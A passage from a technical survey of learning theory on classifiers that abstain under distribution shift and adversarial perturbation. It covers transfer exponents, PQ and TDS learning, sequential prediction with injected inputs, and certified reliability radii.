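Hanneke and Kpotufe propose a measure that distinguishes between such cases. Their marginal transfer exponent is a number γ such that, for some constant C and every rule h in H,

$$C\cdot\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\ne h^*(x)]\ \ge\ \Big(\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne h^*(x)]\Big)^{\gamma}.$$

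If γ = 1, a small error rate on P implies a proportionally small one on Q. In their example, P is uniform on [0,2], Q is uniform on [0,1] and the threshold is at 0.5. Here γ is 1 and C is 2, so with n examples from P, the error on Q falls at a rate of about 1/n. The divergences they compare with γ are 1/4, which would wrongly imply that the error can't fall below 1/4.

γ is larger when P has fewer inputs near the boundary. In the earlier example with density 4|x − 0.5|, γ is 2. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent as giving n examples from P an effective sample size of n^(1/γ) when there is no noise, so 10,000 examples from this P are about as useful as 100 from Q. Like the P→Q disagreement coefficient, γ is asymmetric, because moving from P to Q can be harder than from Q to P.

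A good transfer exponent bounds the error rate but doesn't guarantee coverage, because it compares each rule's error under P and Q separately, whereas the learner abstains wherever any two consistent rules disagree. For example, if the class is intervals, the target is positive at a single point, and P and Q are both uniform on [0,1], then γ and C are both 1 but the learner's coverage is zero. Conversely, a bound on Θ does guarantee a good transfer exponent. If Θ is at most K for every ε, then a rule that errs on a fraction r of P errs only inside DIS(B_P(h*, r)), so it errs on at most a fraction Kr of Q. The transfer condition then holds with γ = 1 and C = K.

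### What unlabelled test inputs reveal

Calculating Θ in advance requires knowing how P and Q behave near the target's boundary, which the learner is still trying to find. A user can instead make assumptions about the shape of both distributions, as the theorems on linear separators do, or combine a limit M on the density ratio with a bound on the ordinary coefficient that holds for every possible target.

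Once the learner has a training sample, running the two-label test on unlabelled inputs from Q is an easier way to estimate coverage. This measures the coverage of that particular learner instead of an average over training samples. If the learner certifies all of 300 random inputs from Q, its coverage under Q is at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If Q changes again, the estimate no longer applies, but the certificates remain correct.

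Hanneke and Kpotufe use unlabelled inputs from Q to bound an error rate instead. In the noise-free case, their method amounts to finding the consistent rule that disagrees with the ERM rule on the largest share of those inputs. In the earlier threshold sample, the consistent thresholds lay between 0.40 and 0.46 and ERM returned 0.43. If Q is uniform on [0.4, 0.6], the reliable learner abstains on 30 per cent of inputs. No consistent rule disagrees with the ERM rule on more than 15 per cent of inputs, so the ERM rule's error rate is at most 15 per cent.

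Hanneke and Kpotufe use this to decide whether to buy more labels from P or from Q. In each round, their procedure roughly doubles the budget for both. It stops when the labelled data from Q suffice or when the largest disagreement, measured on unlabelled inputs from Q, is small enough. The total cost is within logarithmic factors of the minimum, although the procedure never estimates γ. They describe the procedure as theoretical.

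They also prove that using only the more informative of the two labelled samples gives the same error rate as using both, up to constant factors, in the worst case over problems with given exponents. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, refine this with more detailed measures of how P and Q are related, and identify a regime of "strong transfer" in which combining the two samples reduces the error much faster than using either alone.

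A reliable learner, like an active learner, benefits from labels from Q only where the consistent rules disagree. In the example with the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, labelling a point at 0.43 halves the gap whatever the label is, and raises coverage under Q from 70 to 85 per cent.

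## Allowing a small error rate on shifted inputs

When every training example is negative, a reliable learner for intervals has to abstain on every unseen input. A learner that may make a few mistakes can instead label every input negative. The target interval contains no training example, so it must lie inside a single gap between neighbouring examples, and the learner makes mistakes only in that gap.

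*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show why it helps to see the unlabeled test inputs before answering. Its learner abstains in any gap that holds more than k test inputs and labels the rest negative, so it makes at most k mistakes on the test inputs wherever the target is.

Suppose 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test inputs are drawn uniformly from [0,1], and the target is positive only at 0.5. Moving left or right from any test input, the next point is equally likely to be a training example or another test input. The learner abstains on an input if the gap between the nearest training examples on either side of it contains at least k other test inputs, which happens with probability (k+2)/2^(k+1).

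| Mistakes allowed among 1,000 test inputs | Average share of test inputs on which the learner abstains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

Allowing an error rate of 1 per cent raises coverage from zero to 99.4 per cent. But the mistakes can occur on the inputs where they do the most harm. If someone submits the input 0.5 eight times, a learner with k = 10 may label all eight copies negative. If they submit it 500 times, the gap exceeds the limit and the learner abstains.

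### Few errors on Q, few abstentions on P

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general version PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q. For every P, every Q and every target in H, it must achieve, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[a_S(x)=0]\;+\;\Pr_{x\sim Q}[a_S(x)=1,\ h_S(x)\neq h^*(x)]\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

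This guarantee limits the error rate on Q but the abstention rate on P. A limit on abstentions under Q would be more useful, but no learner can guarantee one, because Q may consist entirely of inputs whose labels cannot be inferred from the training data. But if no input is more than Λ times as likely under Q as under P, the abstention rate on Q is at most Λ times the rate on P. For any P and Q, the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs.

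If the 1,000 test inputs in the interval example are instead uniform on [0.4, 0.6], the gaps there hold five test inputs on average. The learner with k = 10 then abstains on about 43 per cent of the test inputs. With 10,000 training examples, the abstention rate falls to about 0.01 per cent.

For other classes, Goldwasser and colleagues give an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Run the ERM oracle on the training sample to get a rule h.
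2. Among the rules that fit the whole training sample, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs, ignoring those on which the learner already abstains.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever c and h disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and label all remaining inputs with h.

The ERM oracle also carries out step 2, using an artificial dataset that contains n+1 copies of each training example and one copy of each remaining test input, which is given the opposite of h's label. Misclassifying one training example then adds more errors than misclassifying all the remaining test inputs, so the oracle fits the training data first.

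The target fits the training sample, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs it still labels, the target would disagree with h on every input h got wrong, and the algorithm would not stop. The error rate on the test inputs is therefore at most ε for every training sample and every set of test inputs, including sets chosen by an adversary who knows the training data, the target and h.

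The abstention rate is only a matter of high probability. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the algorithm never abstains on a training input. A standard VC argument then shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the abstention rate on P is at most

$$\frac2n\left(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2 2n+\log_2\frac2\delta\right).$$

Halving the permitted error roughly doubles this limit. If the user sets ε to balance the two rates, both are of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the error bound, when doubled, also holds for future inputs from Q. For intervals, the theorem requires about 2.5 million training examples and as many test inputs to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, abstention on at most 1 per cent of P and errors on at most 2 per cent of Q. The direct calculation shows that much smaller samples can work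 well.

PAC learning achieves an error rate of order d/n, apart from logarithmic factors, but no PQ learner can match that for every class. Suppose that P gives each of 100 rare inputs a probability of 1/10,000, Q is uniform on those 100, and the target labels one of them positive and everything else negative. After 10,000 training examples, about 37 of the rare inputs remain unseen. If the positive one is among them, the learner can't identify it. Abstaining on all 37 gives an abstention rate of 0.37 per cent on P, while labelling them all negative gives an error rate of 1 per cent on Q. The same mistake gives an error rate of only 0.01 per cent on P. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for every d, there are classes of VC dimension d for which the abstention rate on P and the error rate on Q must add up to at least the order of √(d/n).

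The paper also tests a simplified version of Rejectron on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. In one test set, half the images were near-copies of a few images that a classifier had already misclassified. SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, failed on these. The simplified version trains a second classifier to tell test images from training images, and this classifier detected the near-copies well enough to keep both errors and unnecessary abstentions low. The simplified version does not have Rejectron's guarantee.

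### How hard PQ learning is to compute

The two-label test only requires checking whether some rule fits the data perfectly, which is easy for linear classifiers. Usually no rule fits Rejectron's artificial dataset perfectly, so the oracle has to minimize the number of errors, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker oracle is enough. It has to find a rule that has almost no false positives and misses only slightly more positives than the best rule with no false positives. Researchers call this "reliable learning", but unlike the reliable prediction of earlier sections, it allows a small error rate.

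Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier and divides the inputs by the label it gives them. For the negative part, the algorithm builds a dataset of training examples with their true labels, almost all negative, and test inputs, all labeled positive. The oracle returns a rule that labels test inputs positive but hardly any negative training examples. The algorithm abstains on the inputs that this rule labels positive, and repeats until the rule labels only a few of the remaining test inputs positive. The target function has no false positives on this dataset, and it labels positive every test input that the classifier wrongly labels negative. So if many of these errors remain, the oracle can find a rule that removes about as many test inputs or more. The algorithm treats the positive part the same way, with the labels reversed.

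Dividing the inputs first is necessary. One example uses linear classifiers in the plane whose boundaries pass through the origin. The training inputs are at two opposite points, u and −u, and the test inputs are at u, −u, v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the learner should abstain on v and −v. But no classifier in the class can separate v and −v from the training inputs, because every classifier in it gives opposite points opposite labels. After the division, each part contains one training input and one new input, and a line through the origin can separate them.

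Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any PQ learner can be used to implement their oracle. It follows that PQ learning is probably hard even for conjunctions, which are rules that label an input positive when every condition in a fixed list holds. Conjunctions are easy to PAC learn, but an efficient PQ learner for them would yield an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas (conjunctions joined by "or"), and whether one exists has been an open problem since 1984.

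An easier case is a parity rule, which labels a string of d bits positive if an odd number of the bits in some chosen set are 1. The learner uses linear algebra to work out the label of every input that is a combination of training inputs and abstains on the rest, so it makes no errors. Among n+1 random examples from P, at most d are not combinations of the others, so a learner trained on n examples abstains on average on at most d/(n+1) of inputs from P. With 100 bits and 10,000 training examples, that is about 1 per cent.

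### Rejecting the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the whole test set instead of individual inputs. In this model, called TDS learning, the learner either rejects or returns a classifier for all inputs. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1−δ:

- If it returns a classifier, that classifier errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs from Q.
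- If Q equals P, it accepts.

For thresholds, the learner can count the test inputs between the largest negative and the smallest positive training example, and accept if they make up at most a fraction ε of all test inputs. The same approach works for linear classifiers when the training inputs are Gaussian and the boundary passes through their centre. Without that restriction on the boundary, it can be so far from the centre that a sample of any practical size contains only one label, as can also happen with very short intervals. Finding the disagreement region then takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension d.

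Klivans and colleagues handle this case by comparing moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. If the test inputs' moments match the Gaussian's up to a degree of order log(1/ε), few test inputs can lie far from the centre in any one direction. The label that dominates the training sample is then correct for nearly all test inputs too. The whole algorithm runs in time d^(O(log 1/ε)).

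Moments also give a general method. The learner rejects if any moment up to degree 2k differs noticeably between the test inputs and P. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses its sign as the label. The method works if every rule in the class lies between two polynomials of degree k whose squared difference is small on average under P. The squared difference is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so matching moments keep it small under Q. For some classes, TDS learning takes much longer than PAC learning. To learn convex sets from Gaussian inputs, known PAC algorithms take time about 2^√d for a fixed ε, while every TDS learner needs time of order 2^(cd) for some constant c. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS learning to numerical predictions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid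 units, if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition on their tails.

A TDS learner may reject a harmless shift. Suppose the target's threshold is 0.5, P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 0.3]. A single negative example above 0.3 determines the label of every test input, but a moment test rejects because the average test input is 0.15 instead of 0.5. Tolerant TDS learners must also accept when the total variation distance between P and Q is small, but the distance here is 0.7, so even a tolerant learner could reject.

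PQ learning avoids this all-or-nothing decision. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for a range of classes under particular training distributions, such as the Gaussian. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) covers more classes with a different filter. Its algorithm first fits a classifier. For each of the two labels, it then looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average, counting inputs given the other label as zero, is much larger on the test data than on the training data. It abstains on the inputs where that polynomial is largest, then repeats the search.

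The filter can't require the averages to be equal. If P is uniform on [−1,1], Q is uniform on [0,1] and the threshold is 0, a learner that answers most inputs from P must accept almost all of Q. All the accepted test inputs are then positive, but only half of the training inputs are. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore only require the test average to be at most a fixed multiple of the training average. For DNF formulas with s terms on uniformly random strings of d bits, their algorithm takes time d^(O(log² s)), while the best earlier method took about d^√s. Even ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent is about 48 for s = 1,000, so the algorithm is far from practical.

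These algorithms all assume a particular type of P. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without such an assumption, TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning. The proof turns any TDS learner into a PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner can use its classifier on every input. If it rejects, the rejection is evidence that the two sets of inputs differ, which gives a weak test for whether a single input came from P or Q. Combining many such tests divides the inputs into regions where the TDS learner accepts, regions with almost only training inputs, and regions with almost only test inputs. The PQ learner abstains on the last kind.

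The hardness results for PQ learning thus carry over to TDS learning, including for linear classifiers. But they don't apply if the learner can query the labels of inputs it chooses. Klivans and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that an efficient algorithm can then PQ-learn linear classifiers under any P. The algorithm estimates the target's boundary closely and labels only inputs far enough from the estimate that uncertainty about the boundary can't change their label. It then rescales the remaining training inputs to move more of them away from the boundary, and repeats. With high probability, the estimates are accurate enough that every label it gives is correct.

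### Inputs that arrive one at a time

PQ and TDS learners need a batch of test inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies inputs that arrive one by one. Each is either a clean draw from a fixed distribution μ or an input that an adversary has inserted, and the learner can't tell which. The learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the true label. Wrong predictions always count against it, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. The adversary can insert any number of inputs but can't falsify labels.

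Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a computer that guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. The computer saves time if the guess is correct and wastes work if it is wrong. If it waits instead of guessing, it loses the speed-up, but that loss matters only on ordinary workloads.

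A reliable learner already does well on thresholds. The kth clean input can fall in the disagreement region only if it is the largest negative or the smallest positive among the first k clean inputs, which has probability at most 2/k. Inserted inputs are correctly labeled, so they can only shrink the region. Over a million rounds, the learner makes no mistakes and abstains on at most about 29 clean inputs on average.

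For intervals, a reliable learner may still have to abstain on every clean input. A learner that knows μ and accepts a few mistakes can avoid this. Blanchard and colleagues measure the uncertainty left in a version space V by

$$\Theta_\beta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V),$$

where ρ_k(V) is the probability that the rules in V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way, and β is a parameter that the user sets. For each new input, the learner calculates how much uncertainty would remain after either label. If both labels would leave a lot, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1+β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes. Over T rounds,

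$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected clean abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

For intervals, with T and β both equal to a million, the learner always makes at most 96 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two clean inputs. The 2023 paper gave a bound of order d² log T and conjectured the d log T bound that this result achieves.

If the learner doesn't know μ, the numbers are much larger. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for all classes of finite VC dimension, against an adversary who fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Its mistakes and clean abstentions both grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues improve this to the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. For every VC dimension d, there are classes for which no learner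 can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor. Balancing the two gives about √(dT) of each. For the class of intervals, that is roughly 1,400 of each in a million rounds, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues obtain similar rates against an adversary who reacts to the learner, but only for certain classes, including linear classifiers.

*Learning When to Stop* applies the idea of PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from an expert's examples. The system abstains by handing control back to the expert when the environment has changed.

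### Choosing between a certificate and an error rate

A user can first measure the reliable learner's coverage on unlabelled test inputs. If coverage is high, as it is for thresholds or parities, the user has little reason to accept errors.

If it is low, the choice depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. A bounded error rate suits tasks in which small losses add up over many similar cases, such as sorting mail. It gives little protection to an individual patient, or against a spammer who needs to get only one illegal image past a filter and can target the inputs where the permitted errors fall. If the user can put a price on abstaining, such as the cost of a manual check, a single total cost can replace the separate limits on errors and abstentions. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) takes this approach and derives bounds similar to those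 of PQ learning.

The error bounds for PQ and TDS learning also depend on having enough unlabelled test inputs, and they apply only to the distribution or batch those inputs came from. The operator of an image filter could collect a day's uploads and run Rejectron overnight, but would need a new batch whenever the kind of images being uploaded changed. Certificates of correctness don't require a batch of test inputs. TDS learning suits a single decision about whether to use a classifier at all, for example at a new hospital. PQ learning is more useful if staff can handle the individual cases on which the classifier abstains.

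A learner can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning when the training data underrepresent some of the people the classifier will be used on, as can happen in classifying faces. They recommend collecting more varied data, or in some cases not using machine learning. The same concern applies to any other learner that abstains on unfamiliar inputs.

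A user can also combine the two guarantees. Under realizability, both rules that Rejectron compares in each round fit the training data, so Rejectron abstains only in the disagreement region. It therefore answers every input that the reliable learner certifies, and gives the same label. The user can then run the two-label test on Rejectron's answers to find which are certainly correct, and any mistakes must be among the others.

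## Certifying predictions on inputs an adversary may have moved

The two-label test certifies the label of the input the learner receives. If someone has moved that input, the user may want the label it had before the move. In the running example, where the largest negative training example is 0.40 and the smallest positive one is 0.46, an input moved from 0.39 to 0.47 changes from negative to positive. The training data don't determine which label the learner should match, so the user has to decide that first.

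### Four ways to define a mistake

Balcan and colleagues (2023) define four losses, each equal to 1 if the adversary succeeds and 0 otherwise. Let x be the original input, h the classifier and U(x) the set of points to which the adversary can move x, which always includes x itself.

- Under the constrained adversary loss, the adversary succeeds if U(x) contains a point z with the same true label as x that h gets wrong. This suits a spammer who misspells words to get past a filter, because the email is still spam.
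- Under the true label loss, the adversary succeeds if h(z) ≠ h*(z) for some z in U(x), even if the move changed the true label. This suits a moderator who must judge an edited post as it now stands. It also suits people who genuinely improve their features.
- Under the stability loss, the adversary succeeds if h(z) ≠ h*(x) for some z in U(x). This suits a medical scan that someone has tampered with, because the diagnosis has to fit the patient.
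- The incentive-aware loss is the stability loss with one restriction: inputs whose true label is positive stay where they are. This suits loan applications, where only unqualified applicants have a reason to falsify their figures.

The losses can disagree about the same move. Suppose the target's threshold is 0.43 and the classifier's is 0.45.

| Move | Prediction | Constrained adversary | True label | Stability | Incentive-aware |
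|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 to 0.47 | Positive | No mistake | No mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| 0.42 to 0.44 | Negative | No mistake | Mistake | No mistake | No mistake |
| 0.50 to 0.44 | Negative | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | No mistake |
| 0.50 to 0.39 | Negative | No mistake | No mistake | Mistake | No mistake |

If no permitted move changes the true label, the first three losses are equivalent. Research on image classifiers often assumes this by limiting the adversary to changes that people can't see. The losses also differ in how easily a user can measure them. The stability and incentive-aware losses compare predictions with the original point's label, which the training data contain. The other two depend on the moved point's label, which may be unknown.

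### The reliability radius

The learner sees only z, so it has to allow for every x that the adversary could have moved there. For each z it returns a label h_S(z) and a number r_S(z), the reliability radius. A value of −1 means that it abstains. A value of 0 certifies the label of z itself but promises nothing about moves. A positive value η certifies that the loss is zero for every original closer to z than η:

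$$r_S(z)=\eta>0\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{dist}(x,z)<\eta\ \Longrightarrow\ \ell(h_S,x,z)=0 .$$

Here ℓ(h_S, x, z) is the loss for the single move from x to z. This definition, like the one for unmoved inputs, must hold for every target in H, every sample labeled by that target, and every x and z.

Balcan and colleagues derive the largest radius that any learner can certify under each loss. For the true label and constrained adversary losses, the radius is unlimited throughout the agreement region. The learner can determine the correct label of z there, and that label is never a mistake under these losses, however far z has moved. The learner must abstain in the disagreement region because the adversary may have left the input alone, so even the smallest certificate requires the correct label for z.

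The stability loss is more demanding. The learner can certify a radius η at z only if two conditions hold:

1. Every point closer to z than η lies in the agreement region.
2. The consistent rules give all those points the same label as z. Balcan and colleagues call this the label consistency condition.

Together, these conditions mean that the learner's prediction matches the target's label for every possible original input. Both are necessary. If a point x within that distance lies in the disagreement region, no prediction at z is guaranteed to match x's label. If x lies in the agreement region but has the opposite label to z, a prediction that is correct when z is the original input is wrong when the adversary moved x to z.

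Under the incentive-aware loss, a positive prediction must meet the same two conditions, because an unqualified applicant may have moved to z. A negative prediction in the agreement region has an unlimited radius, because by assumption no positive input has moved.

| Test input | Label | True label and constrained adversary | Stability | Incentive-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Negative | Unlimited | 0.10 | Unlimited |
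| 0.45 | None | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| 0.46 | Positive | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | Positive | Unlimited | 0.14 | 0.14 |

If the adversary moved an input to 0.60 from less than 0.14 away, the original was above 0.46, where all consistent thresholds give a positive label. A radius larger than 0.14 would include points just below 0.46, whose label is unknown.

An unlimited radius is not a stronger guarantee than a radius of 0.14, because it certifies something easier. Under the true label loss, the certificate for 0.60 gives no information about where the input came from. Under the constrained adversary loss, it gives the original's label, but only if the adversary can't change true labels, which the learner can't check. The unlimited radius for rejected loan applicants also depends on an assumption the learner can't check, this time about the applicants' motives. If a rival lowers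 a qualified applicant's score from 0.47 to 0.39, the learner certifies a negative label that is wrong for the original. If a qualified applicant exaggerates, a positive label is still correct.

With all thresholds allowed, the label consistency condition makes no difference in this example, because disputed points always lie between the inputs that are certainly negative and those that are certainly positive. It matters for smaller classes. If H contains only thresholds at multiples of 0.05, then 0.45 is the only one that fits the sample, so there is no disagreement region. The condition limits the radius at 0.60 to 0.15. Without it, the radius would be unlimited, even though inputs below 0.45 are certainly negative.

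The condition also matters when the permitted moves don't form a ball. For a fixed pattern of moves, the learner checks every x from which the adversary could have reached z. If an attacker can leave an input alone or shift it by exactly 0.3, an input at 0.60 may have come from 0.30, 0.60 or 0.90. All three labels are known, but they differ, so the learner must abstain under the stability loss. The learner can certify more inputs when moves go in only one direction. If applicants can only raise their scores, by at most 0.05, it can certify positives from 0.51 upwards and every negative up to 0.40. If they could also lower their scores by that amount, it could certify negatives only up to 0.35.

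### Which inputs keep a certificate after an attack

An adversary who can't cause a wrong certificate may still be able to cause an abstention, or leave the learner with a radius too small to be useful. Coverage under the distribution of ordinary inputs doesn't measure this, because the adversary may move inputs to places where ordinary inputs never occur. Balcan and colleagues therefore count original inputs. For the true label and stability losses, the safely-reliable region at levels η₁ and η₂ is

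$$\{x:\ r_S(z)\ge\eta_2\ \text{ for every } z \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(x,z)\le\eta_1\}.$$

Here η₁ is the strength of the attack and η₂ is the radius that must remain after the attack. The constrained adversary loss counts only moves that preserve the true label. Under the incentive-aware loss, original points with positive labels do not move and need only a radius of η₂.

A certificate for the original's label covers only moves shorter than its radius, so η₂ should be slightly larger than η₁. With η₁ = 0.05, η₂ = 0.06, originals uniform on [0,1] and the target's threshold at 0.43, coverage without an attack is 94 per cent. Under the stability loss, a positive original must start at 0.57 or above, so that the adversary can push it no lower than 0.52, where the radius is still 0.06. A negative original must start at 0.29 or below, so total coverage is 72 per cent. Coverage is 84 per cent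 under the true label and constrained adversary losses, and 83 per cent under the incentive-aware loss.

Balcan and colleagues prove similar bounds for linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin. The inputs follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, and the adversary can move them by a limited Euclidean distance. With a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², the safely-reliable region has at least the following probability, with confidence 1−δ:

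| Loss | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| True label and constrained adversary | 1 − 2η₁ − Õ(√d·ε) |
| Stability | 1 − 2(η₁ + η₂) − Õ(√d·ε) |
| Incentive-aware | 1 − (η₁ + η₂) − Õ(√d·ε) |

The Õ notation omits logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the distribution. As with distribution shift, a sample size that grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, is enough.

As in the proofs for distribution shift, disputed inputs lie either in a narrow band around the target's boundary, of width on the order of √d·ε up to logarithmic factors, or unusually far from the origin. An attack can move an original input up to η₁ closer to the band, and a surviving radius of η₂ requires a further margin of η₂. An input's component perpendicular to the boundary has a probability density of at most 1, so widening the band by η on both sides adds at most 2η to the probability that an input falls in it. Under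 the incentive-aware loss, negative original inputs need only the margin η₁ and positive ones only η₂, so the added probability is about half that under the stability loss.

In two or more dimensions, the proof can ignore label consistency. If no training example lies on the target's boundary, we can tilt that boundary slightly without misclassifying any training example. Inputs close enough to the boundary are therefore always in dispute, and a ball that contains inputs of both labels must contain some of these disputed inputs.

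More training data shrinks only the last term. The others remain because an adversary who can move an input by η₁ can push any original input within that distance of the boundary onto or across it. For η₁ = 0.05 and η₂ = 0.06, the stability bound tends to 78 per cent as the sample grows. With Gaussian inputs, whose density near the boundary is about 0.4, the actual figure tends to about 91 per cent.

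When there are many features, small changes to each can move an input this far. Changing each of 10,000 standardized features by 0.005 moves an input by 0.5, which is enough to reduce even the true label bound to zero. For Gaussian inputs, 38 per cent of original inputs lie within that distance of the boundary, so coverage does fall, but by less than the bound allows.

For the smooth curved boundaries from the section on distribution shift, Balcan and colleagues replace 2η₁ with 2b(C+1)η₁, where b is the highest density of the inputs and C limits the steepness of the boundary. A sideways move of η₁ can change the height of the boundary by up to Cη₁, and a vertical move adds up to η₁. On uniform inputs with C = 1, an attack with η₁ = 0.05 can leave up to 20 per cent of originals uncertified under the true label loss. The stated sample size is again infinite for this class.

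### Computing the radius

Under the stability loss, the radius for a linear classifier is the distance from z to the nearest disputed point. Balcan and colleagues write this as a search for two consistent rules, w and w′, and a point z′ on which they disagree. With labels y_i of −1 or 1, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w,\,w',\,z'}\quad & \lVert z-z'\rVert^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad & y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge 0,\quad y_i\langle w',x_i\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for every training example},\\ & \langle w,z'\rangle\,\langle w',z'\rangle\le 0,\qquad \lVert w\rVert=\lVert w'\rVert=1 .\end{aligned}$$

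The radius is the square root of the minimum. The learner should run the two-label test first, because the minimum is zero both when the learner must abstain and when the radius is 0.

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Balcan and colleagues omit the requirement that w and w′ have length 1 and call the problem a linearly constrained quadratic program. Without that requirement, w = 0 and z′ = z satisfy every constraint, so the minimum is always zero. The constraints also aren't all linear, because one contains the product of ⟨w,z′⟩ and ⟨w′,z′⟩. The revised version adds the missing requirement and describes the problem as non-linear.

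Balcan and colleagues prove their guarantee for the exact minimum, but solvers for non-linear problems often stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Any disputed point they find is at least as far away as the nearest one, so any error makes the reported radius too large. For thresholds, suppose the solver compares 0.42 and 0.44, which disagree at 0.43, and reports a radius of 0.17 for the input 0.60. The true radius is 0.14. If the target's threshold is 0.46, an original input at 0.45 is negative and only 0.15 away, so the certificate is false. A user with an approximate solver needs a proven lower bound on the minimum and should report the square root of that bound.

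Finding the exact minimum can be hard. For an input z that the learner certifies as positive, the nearest disputed point lies at the nearest consistent boundary, so the radius is the smallest value of ⟨w,z⟩ over consistent rules w of length 1. If we rescale each w so that ⟨w,z⟩ = 1, the task becomes finding the longest vector in a polytope. Finding this vector is NP-hard in general, and a suitable training sample can produce a polytope of any shape.

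The two-label test can give a valid radius with less computation. For linear classifiers, the inputs that all consistent rules label positive form a convex set, and so do those they all label negative. If the learner certifies the 2d points at distance s from z along the coordinate axes, all with the same label as z, it can certify their entire convex hull, which includes a ball of radius s/√d around z. In 100 dimensions, this takes 200 tests and certifies a radius of s/10.

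Balcan and colleagues suggest two other approaches. The first replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{h,\,h',\,z'}\ \lVert z-z'\rVert^2+\lambda\Big(\hat R\big(h,S\cup\{(z',0)\}\big)+\hat R\big(h',S\cup\{(z',1)\}\big)\Big),$$

where R̂ is a rule's error rate on the extended sample. At the exact minimum, the distance from z to z′ is never larger than the true radius, because the solution of the original problem has no penalty. But one error costs only λ/(m+1), and choosing z′ = z requires just one. If λ is less than (m+1) times the squared radius, the best choice is therefore z′ = z, and the learner certifies a radius of zero. For the input 0.60 and 100 examples, λ must be at least about 2. Here too, a solver that stops early can overstate the radius.

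The other approach measures how far z is from the ERM rule's boundary and from the origin, and compares these distances with the limits in the proof of the coverage bound. This is fast, but its certificates depend on the distribution being log-concave and can fail with probability δ. The limits also contain a constant that Balcan and colleagues don't specify.

The optimization works for other classes if every line segment between two points with different labels passes through the disagreement region. Linear classifiers and smooth boundaries satisfy this condition, but thresholds at multiples of 0.05 don't. In the earlier example, only one rule fits, so the search finds no disputed point.

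### Attacks on shifted inputs

Certificates stay valid if the original inputs come from a new distribution Q, but the share of those inputs that keep a certificate after an attack can change. Balcan and colleagues measure this share as the probability, under Q, of the safely-reliable region of a learner trained on examples from P.

A shift towards the boundary can make an attack far more damaging. If Q is uniform on [0.4, 0.6] in the running example, coverage without an attack is 70 per cent. With η₁ = 0.05 and η₂ = 0.06, under the stability loss, only original points at 0.57 or above keep a certificate, and these make up 15 per cent of Q. Under the true label loss, 45 per cent of Q keeps a certificate.

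For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues consider a shift of the mean by a vector μ, with P and the unshifted Q both isotropic and log-concave. Their bound for the stability loss is

$$1-2\big(\eta_1+\eta_2+\lVert\mu\rVert\big)-\tilde O(\sqrt d\,\varepsilon).$$

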